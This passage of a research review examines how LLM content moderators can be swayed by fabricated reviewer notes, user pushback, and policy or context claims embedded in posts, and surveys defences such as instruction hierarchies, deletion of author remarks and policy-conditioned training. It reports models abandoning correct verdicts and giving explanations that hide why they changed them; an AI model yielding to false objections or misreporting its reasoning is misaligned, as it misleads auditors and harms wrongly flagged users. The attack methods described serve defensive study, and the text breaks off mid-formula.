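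Lu and colleagues compared four strategies in each direction. In the direct note, they said only that the annotator had chosen the opposite label. In the boundary note, they added a general rule that the annotator had supposedly applied, which defined hate narrowly for whitewashing and broadly for smearing. In the rationale note, they gave reasons specific to the text, which GPT-5.1 had written and people had checked for plausibility. The last strategy combined the rule and the reasons. The rule is a policy claim, and the reasons are mostly context claims. The direct note resembles a status claim because its only information is that somebody has already reviewed the text.

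### Equal accuracy, unequal resistance

The texts came from two collections of labelled English posts, SBIC, which concentrates on stereotypes and social bias, and IHC, which has more hate that is only implied. These are the results on SBIC for the four main models, each facing the note that hurt it most:

| Model | Accuracy before | Most damaging note | Accuracy after | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
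| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% | Boundary and rationale | 63.4% | 24% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 84.8% | Boundary | 43.7% | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% | Boundary and rationale | 22.3% | 71% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78.3% | Boundary and rationale | 45.1% | 42% |

The note disagreed with the model only when the first verdict was right, so the last column is roughly the share of correct verdicts that the model gave up. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on hateful and normal texts, so guessing would score 50%. Three of the models scored lower, so they were adopting the label that the annotator supported rather than guessing.

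GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5 started within a percentage point of each other, but Gemini lost twice as large a share of its accuracy. A test without objections measures how well a model classifies posts, but not how much weight it gives to someone who contradicts it. Claude-4.5 had the best starting accuracy on SBIC, 85.6%, and fell to 37.6%. The direct note alone, which gave no reasons, lowered its accuracy to 41.8%.

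The model's confidence in its first verdict is also a poor predictor of whether it will keep that verdict when someone disputes it. On the normal texts in IHC that Qwen3-8B had judged correctly, it assigned an average probability of 0.97 to the correct label. After the combined note, the average fell below 0.06.

Larger models were no safer in the one family that Lu and colleagues tested at several sizes. Before the rebuttal, the versions of Qwen3.5 with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters scored 64.8%, 74.5% and 78.8% on SBIC. Under the combined note, the order reversed and they scored 42.6%, 24.3% and 19.6%. But the smallest model's 42.6% is misleading, because it called nearly everything hateful. It labelled 80% of the hateful texts correctly, but only 5% of the normal ones.

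More argument did not always work better. Gemini-2.5 kept more of its accuracy when the annotator gave both a rule and reasons (51.6%) than when the annotator gave only the rule. In a manual reading of 200 cases, the researchers found that reasons tended to change verdicts on short or ambiguous texts whose meaning the annotator could fill in, while rules tended to change verdicts on texts that visibly referred to some group, where the verdict depended largely on how broadly the model defined hate. One normal text repeated a joke that Donald Trump had missed the briefing on the Klan always being bad. Gemini-2.5 first called it normal, but called it hateful after reading a broad enough rule.

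The boundary note might be less persuasive on a real platform. The model's instructions defined hate in one sentence, so the model could reasonably take the annotator's rule as a clarification. A moderator with several pages of policy could compare the supposed rule with the real one, but Lu and colleagues did not test that.

Some of the overturned verdicts are also debatable. IHC gives the label "hateful" to a message expressing hope that everything goes well at Berkeley that day, though the researchers say the hatefulness is hard to infer from the words. A model that reverses its verdict on such a text is inconsistent, but it may not have become less accurate in a way that matters to a platform.

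### Why accusations worked better than excuses

Most models were easier to persuade that normal text was hateful than that hateful text was normal. Under the combined note, Gemma4-E4B's accuracy on SBIC's hateful texts fell from 65.0% to 59.8%, while its accuracy on normal texts fell from 91.5% to 30.3%. With the same note, Qwen3-8B correctly classified 38.1% of the hateful texts and 6.4% of the normal ones.

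Lu and colleagues suggest that hateful texts often contain clear signals of harm, whereas normal texts have no equally clear signals of innocence. That seems right, because an annotator who calls a slur harmless has to explain away a word in the text, while one who argues that a text is covertly hostile contradicts nothing in it, since coded language is meant to look innocent. Language models checking software had the opposite weakness in Liu and Gao's experiments, but there a model could refute a false alarm by finding the check reported missing, and a harmless joke contains no comparable evidence.

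The alignment inertia that *GMP* describes may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma4-E4B was reluctant to call texts hateful before the rebuttal and an accusation still moved it far more than an excuse did.

Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.1 were exceptions. Llama-3.1-8B did very badly in both directions but was worse at resisting whitewashing; after the combined note, it correctly classified fewer than 1% of SBIC's hateful texts. GPT-5.1 lost a larger share of its accuracy on hateful texts in SBIC but on normal texts in IHC, so its preferred direction depended on the collection, although Lu and colleagues describe that direction as a stable signature of most models. A platform would have to test both directions on its own posts.

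### When the reviewer is right

Lu and colleagues also tested notes that argued for the correct label. With the combined strategy, these notes raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on SBIC from 75.9% to 97.3%. Accuracy fell to 22.3% when the same kind of note argued for the wrong label, so this model's labels mostly followed the annotator's conclusion.

That makes it possible to estimate how good reviewers would have to be for their notes to help. If a share p of notes argue for the correct label, Qwen3-8B's accuracy afterwards is about

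97.3p + 22.3(1 − p).

This exceeds the original 75.9% only when p is above roughly 71%. Below that, the platform would do better to keep the first verdict and not ask for notes. The estimate assumes that reviewers are equally likely to err on every text, but they probably err most on the hard ones, where the model also needs the most help. An organised group of dishonest reviewers could lower p far more quickly than ordinary mistakes would.

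### A second look with nothing new to see

After the first false note, Lu and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B to reconsider, without arguing for either label. This didn't restore the models' original accuracy. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by a further 9% to 14%, and Qwen3-8B's changed little because it was already low.

The false note stays in the model's context after the request, so the model rereads the same one-sided argument, now alongside its own latest verdict agreeing with it. A bare request to reconsider can also do harm, because a model may take it as a hint that its last answer was wrong. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an instruction to revise, given without a reason, turned 69 of 265 correct solutions to maths problems into wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that on short factual questions, challenges that offered no argument made correct answers wrong, but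 neither challenges nor repeated questions corrected wrong answers. GPT-5.1's decline after the neutral request would fit that pattern.

Neutral requests to reconsider are not always harmful, though. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose the better of two chatbot replies, then to think again. None of the 200 choices changed. No false objection came before the request in that test, which suggests that the lingering note was the main problem in the moderation experiment, although the models and the task were different.

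When Lu and colleagues followed one false note with a second of a different kind, accuracy fell further, by an average of 18.3% for GPT-5.1 and 30.2% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy fell most for Qwen3-8B when the rule came first and the reasons second, and for GPT-5.1 when the order was reversed. A model keeping its verdict after one objection is therefore poor evidence that it would do so after another.

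A model's explanation of its final decision may omit why the verdict changed. When asked to explain its final decisions after boundary notes on IHC, Qwen3-8B acknowledged a change of mind in only 7.9% of cases. In 33.9%, it reread the text and cited new evidence for the annotator's label. An auditor reading those explanations might miss the note's influence. Dutta and Moharir similarly found that judges who reversed a choice usually wrote a new justification that shared little with the old one.

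### Would a longer answer help?

The models in the moderation experiment had to answer in one word, which may have affected the results. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) varied the limit on the reply's length. It asked small open models multiple-choice questions, told them without explanation that their answer seemed wrong, and let them write a response before choosing again. When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens, its accuracy fell by 1.3 points after the challenge, which could be chance. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

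Lee explains the difference with a short formula. If a is the model's accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers that it corrects and k the share of correct answers that it abandons, then the change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak.

Challenging a moderator's verdicts raises its accuracy when its initial accuracy is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong verdicts it corrects and k is the share of correct verdicts it abandons. With long replies, Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its correct ones, so the break-even accuracy was 76%. Its initial accuracy was 66%, so the challenge helped. A moderator with the same two rates but 90% initial accuracy would lose about 8 percentage points, because it would have many correct verdicts to abandon and few wrong ones to correct.

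The extra length helped correct wrong answers but did not protect right ones. Qwen3-4B abandoned slightly more of its correct answers with long replies than with short ones. Another model, OLMo-2 7B, never changed its answer when it had to respond at once, but abandoned 19.7% of its correct answers when it could write freely. A false objection matters most when the first verdict was right, so longer answers might not have helped much against the fabricated annotators. However, Lee's challenge contained no reasons. A moderator with room to write could at least examine a false rationale and find its flaw, but neither experiment measured how often that happens.

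### Four attempts at a defence

Lu and colleagues tested three defences that needed no retraining, on Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B under the combined note. In the first, they placed an opposing annotator's note, with its own rule and reasons, before the false one. In the second, they asked the model, after it had changed its verdict, to check the label again and ignore any instructions in the note. In the third, they asked it to set the annotator's opinion aside and judge the text independently. The results below are for SBIC, with accuracy on hateful texts first and on normal texts second. Gemma4-E4B's overall undefended accuracy was 47.3% in this experiment, a little higher than in the main one.

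| Condition | Qwen3-8B (hateful / normal) | Gemma4-E4B (hateful / normal) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any note | 85.2% / 66.6% | 65.0% / 91.5% |
| False note, no defence | 38.1% / 6.4% | 64.2% / 30.4% |
| Opposing note added | 99.8% / 7.6% | 98.7% / 24.2% |
| Request to check again | 35.4% / 21.1% | 64.8% / 35.1% |
| Request for an independent judgment | 41.6% / 47.0% | 64.8% / 34.3% |

With the opposing note, Qwen3-8B labelled 99.8% of the hateful texts as hateful, but also 92.4% of the normal ones. With one annotator on each side, it nearly always chose the more serious label. Its overall accuracy rose to 53.7%, which is close to what a moderator would get by flagging everything. Gemma4-E4B did worse on normal texts with the opposing note than with no defence.

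The defence also used information that a platform wouldn't have. The opposing notes always supported the correct label, even for texts that the model had first misjudged, so accuracy on hateful texts could rise above its level before the attack. A real platform could only write notes supporting its existing verdicts, some of which would be wrong.

Asking for an independent judgment was more even-handed, but how much it helped depended heavily on the model. Qwen3-8B regained about 41% of the accuracy it had lost on SBIC and 45% on IHC, while Gemma4-E4B regained 7% on both. Lu and colleagues attribute the gap to each model's initial leaning towards one label. That explanation doesn't fit well, because Qwen3-8B leaned towards "hateful", yet almost all of its recovery came from returning to "normal". It remains unclear why Gemma4-E4B hardly responded.

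A model that has read a persuasive note can't easily ignore it when judging the post again. The platform could instead start a new session containing only the policy and the post. This would restore the accuracy of the first verdict, but it would also bring back its errors and discard any honest corrections in the note.

The fourth defence was fine-tuning, which appeared to work far better than the others. After Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of false notes, its score on SBIC under the combined attack rose from 22.3% to 84.6%. Llama-3.1-8B went from 4.2% to 86.2%. Accuracy without any note also rose, from 76.0% to 87.6% for Qwen3-8B, so the models had also learned how the annotators of these collections label texts. The researchers did not report whether the trained models still accepted honest corrections. A model that ignored every note would have produced the same scores,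 but it would have made human review pointless.

### Does the objector need authority?

The fabricated notes carried the authority of a trained reviewer, whose input a moderation model should usually give weight to. An author who disputes a removal lacks that authority, so the figures above may overstate what an author could achieve by arguing after the verdict.

There is some evidence that judges change their choices more often when a challenge cites experts. Dutta and Moharir challenged their judges' choices in several ways, always in favour of the reply that the judge had rejected. On average, 49% of the choices flipped, compared with 74% when the challenge cited experts who disagreed. In a second version, they picked the favoured reply without regard to the judge's choice, and 19.4% of choices flipped, or 31.7% with the experts. In this version, the judges moved away from the favoured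 reply about as often as towards it, so the challenge may have made their choices less stable without steering them towards that reply.

Qwen3-8B, by contrast, followed the annotator closely in both directions. The disagreement between the studies may not matter much for moderation, because someone who disputes a verdict dislikes it, and if there are only two possible verdicts, any change gives them the one they want. The first version of the test is therefore closer to an adversary's position, although both judges it used are old models.

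Ordinary users can overturn answers too. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, took multiple-choice questions on which two language models disagreed. They showed one model the other's answer and reasoning, either as a user's reply in the conversation or side by side with its own answer for a neutral comparison. GPT-4.1 abandoned 23.5% of its correct answers when a user objected and 13.4% when it compared the two answers. The figures for Llama-4-Maverick were 49.6% and 25.7%. Seven of the eight models yielded more often in conversation than in the neutral comparison; GPT-4o mini was the exception.

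Objections were more persuasive when they gave reasons, even wrong ones. On average, the models abandoned 16.4% of their correct answers when the objection only stated a different answer in a formal tone, and 45.2% when it included full reasoning. They abandoned even more, 75.7%, when the objection casually asserted what the answer should be without giving reasons. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to the casual tone. But the formal objections in their examples also asked the model to take its earlier analysis into account, and the casual ones did not, so that request may explain some of the difference.

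This looks inconsistent with the moderation experiment, in which the direct note was usually the weakest, possibly because that note contained an annotator's label followed by a request for a judgment, while the flat assertion specified what the model's answer should be.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that naming an alternative answer usually shifts a model more than expressing doubt does, and that repeated pushback overturns more answers. A user can doubt the answer to a multiple-choice question without naming an alternative, because several remain. But when a moderator chooses only between "hateful" and "normal", doubting one label amounts to proposing the other.

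Of the formats Kim and Khashabi tried, side-by-side comparison best separated good objections from bad ones. A platform could use it by showing a model both readings of a post without revealing which was the original verdict. This may not work, though. The opposing note also put two arguments side by side, and it failed because the models chose the harsher label.

The models in these studies are no longer current, and nobody has published the reviewer experiment on the successors to GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5. *FIGS* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations over several turns and found that they were still often sycophantic, favouring agreement with the user over accuracy. Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced this in all eight, but it also made most of them colder towards users who needed warmth, which would be a smaller drawback in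 a moderator than in a chatbot.

### False reports as arguments

Smearing has a long history on social media, where people have mostly done it by filing large numbers of complaints. Meta defines mass reporting as coordinated abuse of its reporting systems to get accounts or content "incorrectly taken down". In 2021 it removed a network in Vietnam that had falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against the network's targets. Meisner (2023), in *The weaponization of platform governance*, studied mass reporting as harassment of people who earn their living from online content.

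Inform Africa's *When AI Moderation Becomes a Weapon* (2026) reports that Ethiopian TikTok creators, including one with 5.4 million followers, blame a wave of video removals on coordinated reports, which they believe were meant to trigger automated moderation. This remains an allegation because the creators can't see why their videos were removed.

If a platform passes the reporter's explanation to a reasoning moderator, one well-written false complaint might achieve what used to take hundreds. Even GPT-5.1, the most resistant of the main models, made more errors on SBIC's normal texts when a false annotator gave a rule and reasons. Of 1,000 acceptable posts like these, it would have wrongly flagged about 99 before the notes and 294 after them. A stranger's report would carry less authority than an annotator's note, and platforms don't disclose how much of a report's text their models read.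 Passing on only the category of the complaint would give a false reporter much less opportunity to persuade the model.

False copyright claims already work more by argument than by volume. Citizen Lab's *Inside the Fake Copyright Racket Silencing News Outlets* (2026) describes people who copy a news outlet's material to a website, backdate the copy and claim to own the original. Alberto Fittarelli, a senior researcher there, says that review systems are "geared towards accepting a claim based on superficial evidence", which leaves the outlet to prove that it published first. Like the annotator's rationale, the fabricated website gives the reviewer a specific, plausible reason to decide against an innocent party.

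Rules against abusive reporting target repeated abuse. Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse* reproduces, requires platforms to stop processing notices from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones, after a warning and for a reasonable period. It doesn't cover a person who files a single false report with a plausible rationale, because one report isn't frequent and the rationale keeps it from being manifestly unfounded. To discover that the rationale was false, the platform would have to compare it with the post, a task at which the models in the reviewer experiment often failed.

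## Can the moderator be trained or instructed to resist?

A platform can try to make a reasoning moderator harder to persuade while still showing it the whole policy and the whole post. It can mark the post as material to judge, train the moderator to rank instructions by source, delete the author's remarks before the moderator judges the post, let the moderator reason longer, or train it on examples designed to mislead it. These defences work best against embedded instructions and worst against context claims.

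### Marking the post as data

The easiest defence is to mark where the post begins and ends and tell the model to judge everything in between. Some operators also repeat their instructions after the post, which is called the sandwich defence. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, found that the sandwich defence made GPT-5-Mini better at following its operator's rules but slightly weakened its other abilities. They also trained a more resistant version of the model. Prompts and checks of this sort added little robustness to that version and weakened its other abilities more, and some made it less robust.

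Moderation models differ in how clearly their input separates the policy from the post. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* documents a format that puts both in one user message, under plain headings. Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* page describes software that puts the policy in the system message, which chat models learn to treat as coming from the operator. Even then, Ye and colleagues found that a post written in the platform's style can pass for the platform's own text.

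The operator can also tell the model to be wary of the post. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested system prompts that included vague or explicit reminders about which instructions take priority. It found that such prompts mostly change a judge's overall leniency (c in signal detection theory) and have less effect on its ability to tell good cases from bad (d′). If this holds for moderation, a model told to distrust authors would catch more false parody labels mainly by rejecting more posts of every kind, including real parodies.

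### Ranking instructions by source

OpenAI trains its models to follow a fixed order of authority: system messages first, then the developer's, then the user's, and finally text returned by tools such as a search engine. Guo and colleagues express the rule in terms of sets of responses. B₀ contains every possible response, and Cᵢ contains those that satisfy the instructions from the i-th source, starting with the most trusted:

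Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

The model can either approve or reject the advertisement that promises to halve electricity bills. The operator's policy, correctly applied, requires it to reject the advertisement. The seller's order to approve it conflicts with that policy, so the model ignores the order.

The same rule gives a worse result when the policy doesn't settle a borderline post. Either verdict then complies with the policy, so under the rule the model should follow the seller's instruction. That suits a chatbot, whose users have a right to ask for things, but a moderator should give the author of a post no authority. The operator therefore needs to say explicitly that nothing in a post can direct the verdict.

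To train a model to follow the ranking of instructions, Guo and colleagues used simple tasks, such as never revealing a PIN, and wrote a program to check each response. A second model wrote messages that conflicted with the task, tried them on the model being trained, and revised them using the results. The model being trained received a reward when it followed the higher-ranked instruction. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, because otherwise the model could have scored well by refusing anything suspicious.

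Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and offered bounties for success. The attackers could refine their attempts after each failure, and they succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. When a second copy of the trained model checked the responses, the rate fell to 7.1%.

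The success rate per attempt was only 0.4% against the trained model, but attackers made an average of 52 attempts per task. A scammer who can resubmit an advertisement freely can also make many attempts. Defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt. When Guo and colleagues trained a model to attack the improved one, the attacking model's success rate rose throughout training.

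Models built for moderation do not necessarily rank sources of instructions well. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to put system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages. But OpenAI (2025), in its *Performance and baseline evaluations* of the two models, reports that they did worse on most tests of this ranking than the general-purpose models they came from. In one test, the system message forbade a phrase unless the user met a secret condition, and the user tried to get the model to say it anyway. The larger moderation model resisted 72.8% of the time and its parent 78.0%, while the smaller one resisted 51.2% of the time and its parent 63.9%.

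OpenAI could not explain the decline. It ran these tests in a chat setting, so they don't measure how often a post could control a moderator's verdict. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes how general-purpose models, too, can internally give too much weight to a lower-ranked request, even after being trained to follow the ranking.

Moderation also involves more sources than the standard ranking has levels. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that developers fix a small set of role labels during training. A moderator may receive text from the policy team, the platform's records, a human reviewer, a user who reported the post and the post's author. If a reviewer's note and the author's biography both arrive in the user message, the ranking can't place one above the other. For the same reason, the ranking helps against a false status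 claim only if real clearances reach the model in a higher-ranked message than the post.

### A claim is not an instruction

Ranking sources, like any separation of instructions from data, does little to counter the seller's parody remark. The remark contains no instruction, so it adds no set Cᵢ to the calculation. A model that ranks sources perfectly can still approve the advertisement if it mistakenly concludes that the operator's exception for parody applies.

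Giving the author's words less authority doesn't solve this, because the moderator may still have good reason to believe them. A surgeon who uploads a video of an operation has no authority over the moderator, but the surgeon's description may be the best available evidence of what the video is for.

The other kinds of statement are easier to judge by who made them. The operator's message outranks the post and already defines what the rule covers, so the model can reject a policy claim that contradicts it. A status claim is about the platform's own actions, so the author is the wrong source for it. But the author may be the only person who knows a post's purpose.

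The training methods reflect this difference. Guo and colleagues excluded tasks that a program could not grade objectively, and the grading programs had to work whatever the attacker wrote. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) likewise creates its training examples by running programs that carry out two conflicting instructions. A program can check whether a model revealed a PIN, but checking whether a model was right to accept a parody claim requires judging the whole post, which is the task the model is learning.

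### Deleting the author's remarks

A platform could have one model delete everything a post says about itself and another judge what remains. Deleting embedded instructions and status claims would lose very little, since a correct moderator ignores them anyway.

Experiments that add persuasive text give a rough idea of how much deleting it could help. Hwang and colleagues tested four graders on six sets of mathematics problems. In their main results, stressing the effort behind a flawed solution raised its average grade in 23 of the 24 combinations of grader and problem set, while appeals to pity did so in seven. Where a technique worked, the average increase ranged from 0.9% for pity to 3.6% for claims about the grader's earlier decisions. Prompts designed to counter the persuasion removed only part of the effect, so deleting the text might work better than warning the model about it. But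 these are small effects on old models, and the gain from deletion would be small too.

Deleting a context claim can destroy the evidence that the policy requires. Under Meta's rule on quoting dangerous organisations, deleting a caption could turn a journalist's report into a violation. Often there is no separate remark to delete, because someone who writes that a rumour is false repeats the rumour in the same sentence. The model that does the deleting also has to read the whole post, so the post's author could try to persuade that model.

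A platform could instead judge each post twice, with and without the author's remarks. If the verdicts differ, the decision depends on what the author claims, and the platform knows which claim to check. This roughly doubles the computation and doesn't establish whether the claim is true, but it would keep human reviewers from spending time on remarks that don't change the verdict.

### Teaching a model to follow the written policy

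Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a policy in a prompt cannot fully govern a model's behaviour. The tendency of models in *GMP* to flag language that the rules allowed is an example. In December 2025, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, presented a small model trained to set such habits aside. They call the method Contradictory Example Training, and it has five steps:

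1. They write a policy for one type of harm, with a definition, a list of what it covers, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples.
2. They test whether the policy is clear. Claude 3 Opus rewrites it in different words with the same meaning, and a labelling tool based on GPT-4 applies both versions to the same posts. People review only the posts on which the two versions disagree, then correct labels and clarify the policy. They repeat this until the agreement between the versions, measured by F1, exceeds 0.9.
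3. They write four more versions, from very permissive to very strict. For some harms they also make versions that differ in one definition, such as whether a hate-speech policy protects a particular group.
4. They label the same posts under every version, so a post can be a violation under one policy and acceptable under another.
5. They train Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, on the combinations of policy, post and label. It answers with a single token, 1 if the post meets the policy's criteria and 0 if it doesn't.

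If three of five policies forbid an insult and two allow it, a model that ignores the policy gives the same answer every time and gets at most three right. In general, if a share p of the policies forbid a post, such a model's accuracy on that post can't exceed the larger of p and 1 − p. To do better, a model has to use the policy text.

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE and GPT-4o on posts and policies they had kept out of CoPE's training. CoPE had the higher F1 score for hate speech (91% to 87%), toxic speech (90% to 75%), sexual content (89% to 82%) and harassment (73% to 30%), and the two models tied on self-harm at 88%. These tests may favour CoPE because their labels came from the same process as its training labels. On Ethos, an outside benchmark for hate speech, both models scored 84%, and Llama Guard 3, which has a fixed list of harms, scored 83%.

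In May 2026 Zentropi, the company behind CoPE, released a successor, CoPE-B, and compared both with newer models. These are F1 scores:

| Type of content | CoPE | CoPE-B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Harassment | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Hate speech | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Sexual content | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Toxic speech | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
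| Violence | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

CoPE-B's lead over GPT-5.4 comes from toxic speech. Without that category, both average about 0.81, which is still impressive for CoPE-B, a much smaller model. The toxic-speech result is roughly what the training method should produce. CoPE's developers define toxicity narrowly, as incivility towards other people in the conversation. GPT-5.4 caught every violation, but 59% of the posts it flagged were acceptable, which suggests that it was applying a broader definition than the written one.

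### Does closer reading stop a false policy claim?

CoPE's training could have made it either resistant or susceptible to such arguments. The policy always contained the rule that determined the label, so the model may have learned to ignore claims about the rules that appear outside the policy. But it also learned that changing one definition can reverse the label. The seller's remark that the rule covers only products that injure people resembles the narrow definitions in the policies CoPE was trained on, and in CoPE-B's format only a heading separates the policy from the seller's text. Chance and Chang found a similar trade-off, in that only the systems that take their policy from the prompt responded to added explanations.

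Neither the CoPE paper nor Zentropi's model card reports a test with policy claims inside posts. High accuracy on ordinary posts doesn't show whether the model resists such claims, because few ordinary posts contain them. The developers could adapt the method by adding false policy claims to some training posts and leaving the labels unchanged. For Lu and colleagues, similar training on false reviewers' notes appeared to work much better than defensive prompts.

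CoPE's training offers little protection against false context claims. Chakrabarti and colleagues left out criteria that depend on whether a claim is true or what the author intended, because they needed policies that different readers would apply the same way. Zentropi warns that CoPE-B can't make decisions that require outside verification unless the operator supplies the information. A platform could rewrite an exception to depend on visible features, such as whether a supposed parody has a purchase link. That would suit a model like CoPE, but authors could then learn which features to include or avoid.

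### Applying exceptions correctly

A model that respects the operator's policy can still misapply it. SafePyramid, which Zhang and colleagues released in June 2026, showed that accuracy falls sharply when policies contain exceptions. In 54% of the GPT-5.5 errors the researchers sampled on explicit, independent rules, the model had matched words without checking the rule's scope or the speaker's position. For example, a chatbot mentioned that some people might credit an AI as a co-author, then explained that most academic guidelines don't allow it. GPT-5.5 flagged the chatbot for suggesting co-authorship.

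The most common error involving exceptions, at 43% of the sample, was applying an exception when the conversation did not meet its conditions. For example, one policy had an exception for users who asked only for ethical reasoning about religious freedom and child welfare. A user asked one such question but also wanted detailed criteria for judging real cases. GPT-5.5 applied the exception because of the one question.

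Zhang and colleagues found that breaking up the task helped considerably. Instead of asking for every violation at once, they asked about one rule at a time and supplied the parts of the policy that affected it. The table gives the share of cases in which the model identified exactly the right set of violations:

| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | The same in invented terms |
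|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model went from 2.0% to 42.3% on policies with exceptions, so its main difficulty was probably keeping track of how the rules fit together. A platform could prepare its policy in this way, since it knows which exceptions belong to which rules. But these policies had about 29 rules on average, and judging every post against each rule separately would be expensive. The method also helps only with identifying what an exception requires. If the exception depends on the author's purpose, the model still has to decide whether to believe the author.

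### Reasoning for longer

More reasoning helps mainly when the rules are complicated. Extra reasoning effort hardly changed GPT-5.5's results on SafePyramid's independent rules. Zentropi tested models on policies written to be unambiguous. Raising the effort from low to default improved gpt-oss-120b's average F1 from 0.73 to 0.75, while gpt-oss-20b stayed at 0.72.

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason about conflicts between system and user messages before they answer. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the training requests to conflict with the system message. The model should reject the conflicting part of a request and still answer the rest. A moderator that did this would ignore the seller's instruction and still judge the advertisement, which is better than refusing to return a verdict.

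A model can reason at length without reasoning carefully about the policy. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. A platform could ask the model to quote the relevant rule before deciding. Majumdar and colleagues asked for quotations in a message after the verdict, so the quotations could help explain a decision but could not have improved it.

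The compute that reasoning requires is another obstacle. ROOST, an organisation that supports open-source safety tools, notes that reasoning models may produce hundreds of tokens for each decision, whereas CoPE-B produces one. However long a model reasons, it may not detect a false statement of purpose if nothing in the post contradicts it.

### Training on rewritten violations

Some evasion relies on harmless wording that a model has learned to associate with acceptable posts. *Disarming Strategic Text*, a Microsoft paper by Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues (2025), describes a method meant to break that association. Several language models identify the words that make a post a violation, and the researchers keep the passages on which the models agree. A model then rewrites only those passages to comply with the policy. A model judges the new version, and the researchers keep it for training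 only if the verdict has changed.

In the electricity advertisement, the rewrite might replace the promise to halve bills with an accurate description of the device and keep the seller's parody remark. The training data would then contain the remark once in a violating post and once in an acceptable one. Across such pairs, the remark's ratio in a naive Bayes filter would be 1, so it would not affect the score.

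Meisheri and colleagues tested this on real advertisements and toxic comments. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a classifier's performance across all thresholds, rose by up to 6.3 points. Adding more rewritten examples did not always help, and the best proportion depended on the task.

This should help against a parody remark that works only because its words sound harmless. But if every pair keeps the surrounding text and changes the violation, the model could learn that surrounding text never matters and overlook the caption that makes a quotation count as news reporting. The training data would also need pairs that keep the offending words and change the setting, so that a real exception applies to only one version.

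For context claims, the most useful pairs would contain the same claim, true in one post and false in the other. Developers can write such pairs when the difference is visible in the posts, as with a parody that has a purchase button and one that doesn't. But suppose a teacher and someone who wants to shock teenagers upload the same clip with the same caption. A moderator that sees only the policy and the post receives identical inputs, so it has no basis for treating the two uploads differently.

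In the earlier example of 10,000 flagged posts, once 60% of violators had copied the statement of educational purpose, only 30% of the posts containing it were exempt. If those posts were otherwise indistinguishable, a moderator would make the fewest errors by rejecting all of them, and would still be wrong about 30%. Training could not reduce that error rate, but a fact from outside the post could, such as a platform record that one of the accounts belongs to a school.

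## Can stored precedents decide in place of a written policy?

Markers, source rankings and special training all leave the policy and the post together in one model's context. A platform can instead replace the policy with a precedent library, a store of past cases with labels, and give each new post the label of the cases it most resembles. If the seller of the electricity gadget writes that the rule covers only products that injure people, the moderator has no written rule in its context to reinterpret.

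Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote, has developed a system of this kind. In *CaseLaw* (also listed as *Case as Judge*), Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that the meaning of a post stays fairly stable while the rules about it keep changing, so they store the two separately.

### From a post to a vote

CaseLaw processes each post in four steps:

1. A model called NoteCap reads the post, including any text in images, transcribed speech and sampled video frames. It fills in five fields: evidence spans (usually six to eight suspicious phrases or sentences, copied word for word), a core claim of about 150 to 200 words, a topic, a subtopic and an expression type, such as "complaint".
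2. A second model, the encoder, converts these fields into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. Search software finds the 16 precedents whose embeddings are closest to the post's, from a library of 40,000.
4. Each of the 16 votes for its own label if its similarity to the post reaches a threshold stored with that precedent. If none reaches its threshold, a person decides.

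Xiaohongshu trained NoteCap on 100,000 posts that annotators had broken down into the five fields, then froze it. Its instructions describe the fields but omit the current policy. Each precedent also has a written rationale, but only auditors use it.

To state the voting rule, let sᵢ be the similarity between the post and precedent i, and τᵢ that precedent's threshold. For each label ℓ, let n(ℓ) be the number of retrieved precedents with that label for which sᵢ ≥ τᵢ, and m(ℓ) their average similarity. Then

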